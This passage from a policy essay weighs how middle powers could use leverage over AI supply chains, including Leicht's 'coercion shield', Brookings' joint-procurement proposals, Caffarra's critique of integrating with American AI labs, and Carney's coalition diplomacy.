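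Leicht wants to protect a joint AI project with what he calls a "coercion shield". The project would need American chips, and Washington could easily stop the sales. If it did, the members would restrict supplies of EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Leicht aims the threat partly at Nvidia, which needs these supplies to stay in business and has influence in Washington. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue.

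He thinks this could work because the United States would only have to keep selling chips to a project that many Americans might not take seriously anyway. But he calls the plan "a highly risky bet". It would use up leverage that could otherwise win access to American models, and the threat might fail once intelligence agencies began to fear the project's success.

The shield also has practical weaknesses. Chip factories can keep running the EUV machines they already have, so a ban on new ones would take a long time to reduce production. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would work faster, but ASML makes important components in the United States, and Brookings notes that American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. A shortage would also hurt the coalition, because its own Nvidia chips come from the same factories.

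Withholding memory chips would have a quicker effect, but the threat is much weaker without South Korea. A third supplier, Micron, is American, and a chokepoint is much less effective if even one large supplier stays outside the coalition.

Brookings argues that middle powers should make the dependence on both sides more visible and better organised, to give everyone a reason to show restraint. It advises against using these positions as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It also recommends stockpiles of chips, several suppliers and software that can move between clouds, so that a cut-off would do less harm.

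Recent experience partly supports both views. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in its dispute over American tariffs. The pressure worked, at least for a time, and that autumn the two governments suspended several of their measures against each other. But in December the United States founded Pax Silica, partly to find other suppliers. Middle powers are less able to take such risks than China, because many of them depend on the United States for their defence.

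The most defensible form of joint leverage is probably a private warning that members would respond together to a ban on chips, alongside the precautions Brookings recommends. The country that acted would need support, since Washington could punish the Netherlands alone for a decision that protected eight others. Gros and Tocci (2026), in *Europe as Central Power*, propose a compact between the EU and like-minded countries that includes mutual support against economic coercion. Joint leverage could also work against China. IEP@Bocconi's *Why Europe Risks Losing its Strategic Moment* cites a study finding that the EU and Japan could gain significant bargaining power over Beijing by pooling their strengths.

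### Buying together

Public purchasing is a less confrontational form of leverage. According to Brookings, public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. The gigafactory tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, or about 0.5% of that annual spending.

Brookings proposes that governments promise to spend a fixed share of their budgets for areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics on suppliers from any member country. Japanese and German robot makers could then compete for hospital contracts in each other's countries. Companies could borrow against the promised orders, as Airbus could with its first airline contracts, and their products would collect useful data once in use.

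Allies can pool their purchasing power almost perfectly, because a contract for 10,000 robots is worth the same to the seller whether one government signs it or five do. A small group can begin without waiting for the rest. Reciprocal contracts also discourage members from leaving, since their companies would lose access to the other members' tenders.

World trade rules and EU law limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings would rely on national security exceptions, but these would not cover every purchase. Most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, which have little to do with AI. A joint buyer could negotiate lower prices or a guaranteed share of scarce compute, but its contract would not help if Washington ordered the supplier to stop supplying it.

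### Integration as leverage or dependence

Another proposal is for European manufacturers to work closely with American AI laboratories. In the essay *Alliance Engine*, Leicht argues that Europe has the factories and industrial data while the United States has the best models. If the two became tightly integrated, American developers would need European industry too much to cut it off or exploit it.

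Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, attacked this idea in October 2026. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) asks who would control the combined system and keep the profits. She thinks the American companies would, as they already do in cloud computing, and describes the plan as "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". A month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she objected to the assumption that Europe should accept almost any terms for access to frontier models.

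Her argument is strongest about what happens after the deal. Suppose a carmaker spends three years fitting its production line to an American model, and switching to another would cost $100 million. The developer can then raise its price by nearly that much before the carmaker leaves. The developer depends on the carmaker far less, because it has thousands of other customers. And if the carmaker has let the developer train on its factory data, the developer can withdraw the model and still keep what it learned.

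Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and software instead. But this plan faces the same shortages of money, chips and time as the other joint projects, and factories that wait for a European alternative may lose ground to Chinese competitors. Leicht is right that an American developer would hesitate to lose a large and profitable group of customers, but the government imposed the June controls, and it did not share that concern.

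A manufacturer could get much of the benefit with less risk by keeping its data at home, testing an open-weight model on the same tasks and writing a right to switch into the contract. If switching costs fell to $10 million, the supplier could exploit the carmaker far less. Governments could make such terms a condition of public contracts, which would help a large group of firms more than each could help itself.

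### Carney's coalitions

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has become the best-known advocate of cooperation between middle powers. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the old order had suffered a "rupture" and that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon. *Conscious Uncoupling* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2026) quotes his advice that middle powers should "act together" and his warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu".

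Sceptics noticed that he had just come from Beijing. Michel Duclos, writing for the Institut Montaigne, a French research institute, reports that some in Davos wondered whether a middle power's only leverage was to choose one protector over another. Duclos himself blames the middle powers' lack of progress mainly on their failure to organise and agree on a common agenda.

Carney kept up the theme after the American controls on AI models. In June, on his way to the G7 summit, he said that a country could not rely on "one grouping, one country to provide the answers" (Winnipeg Free Press, *Carney wise to keep options open*, 2026). Before an autumn Canada–EU summit in Montreal, Canadian foreign-policy experts called for a Middle Power Charter on independence and shared technology. Tapscott (2026) supported the idea in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* and wanted AI at the centre of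 it.

Canada's own policy commits it to less than a permanent bloc would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes it as a mix of domestic AI capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. Countries could form such coalitions, each with different members, to buy chips, share warnings about cyberattacks or test models. Britain, which hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, could lead a coalition on cyber defence without giving up its American ties. A joint project to build frontier models would need a much firmer commitment.
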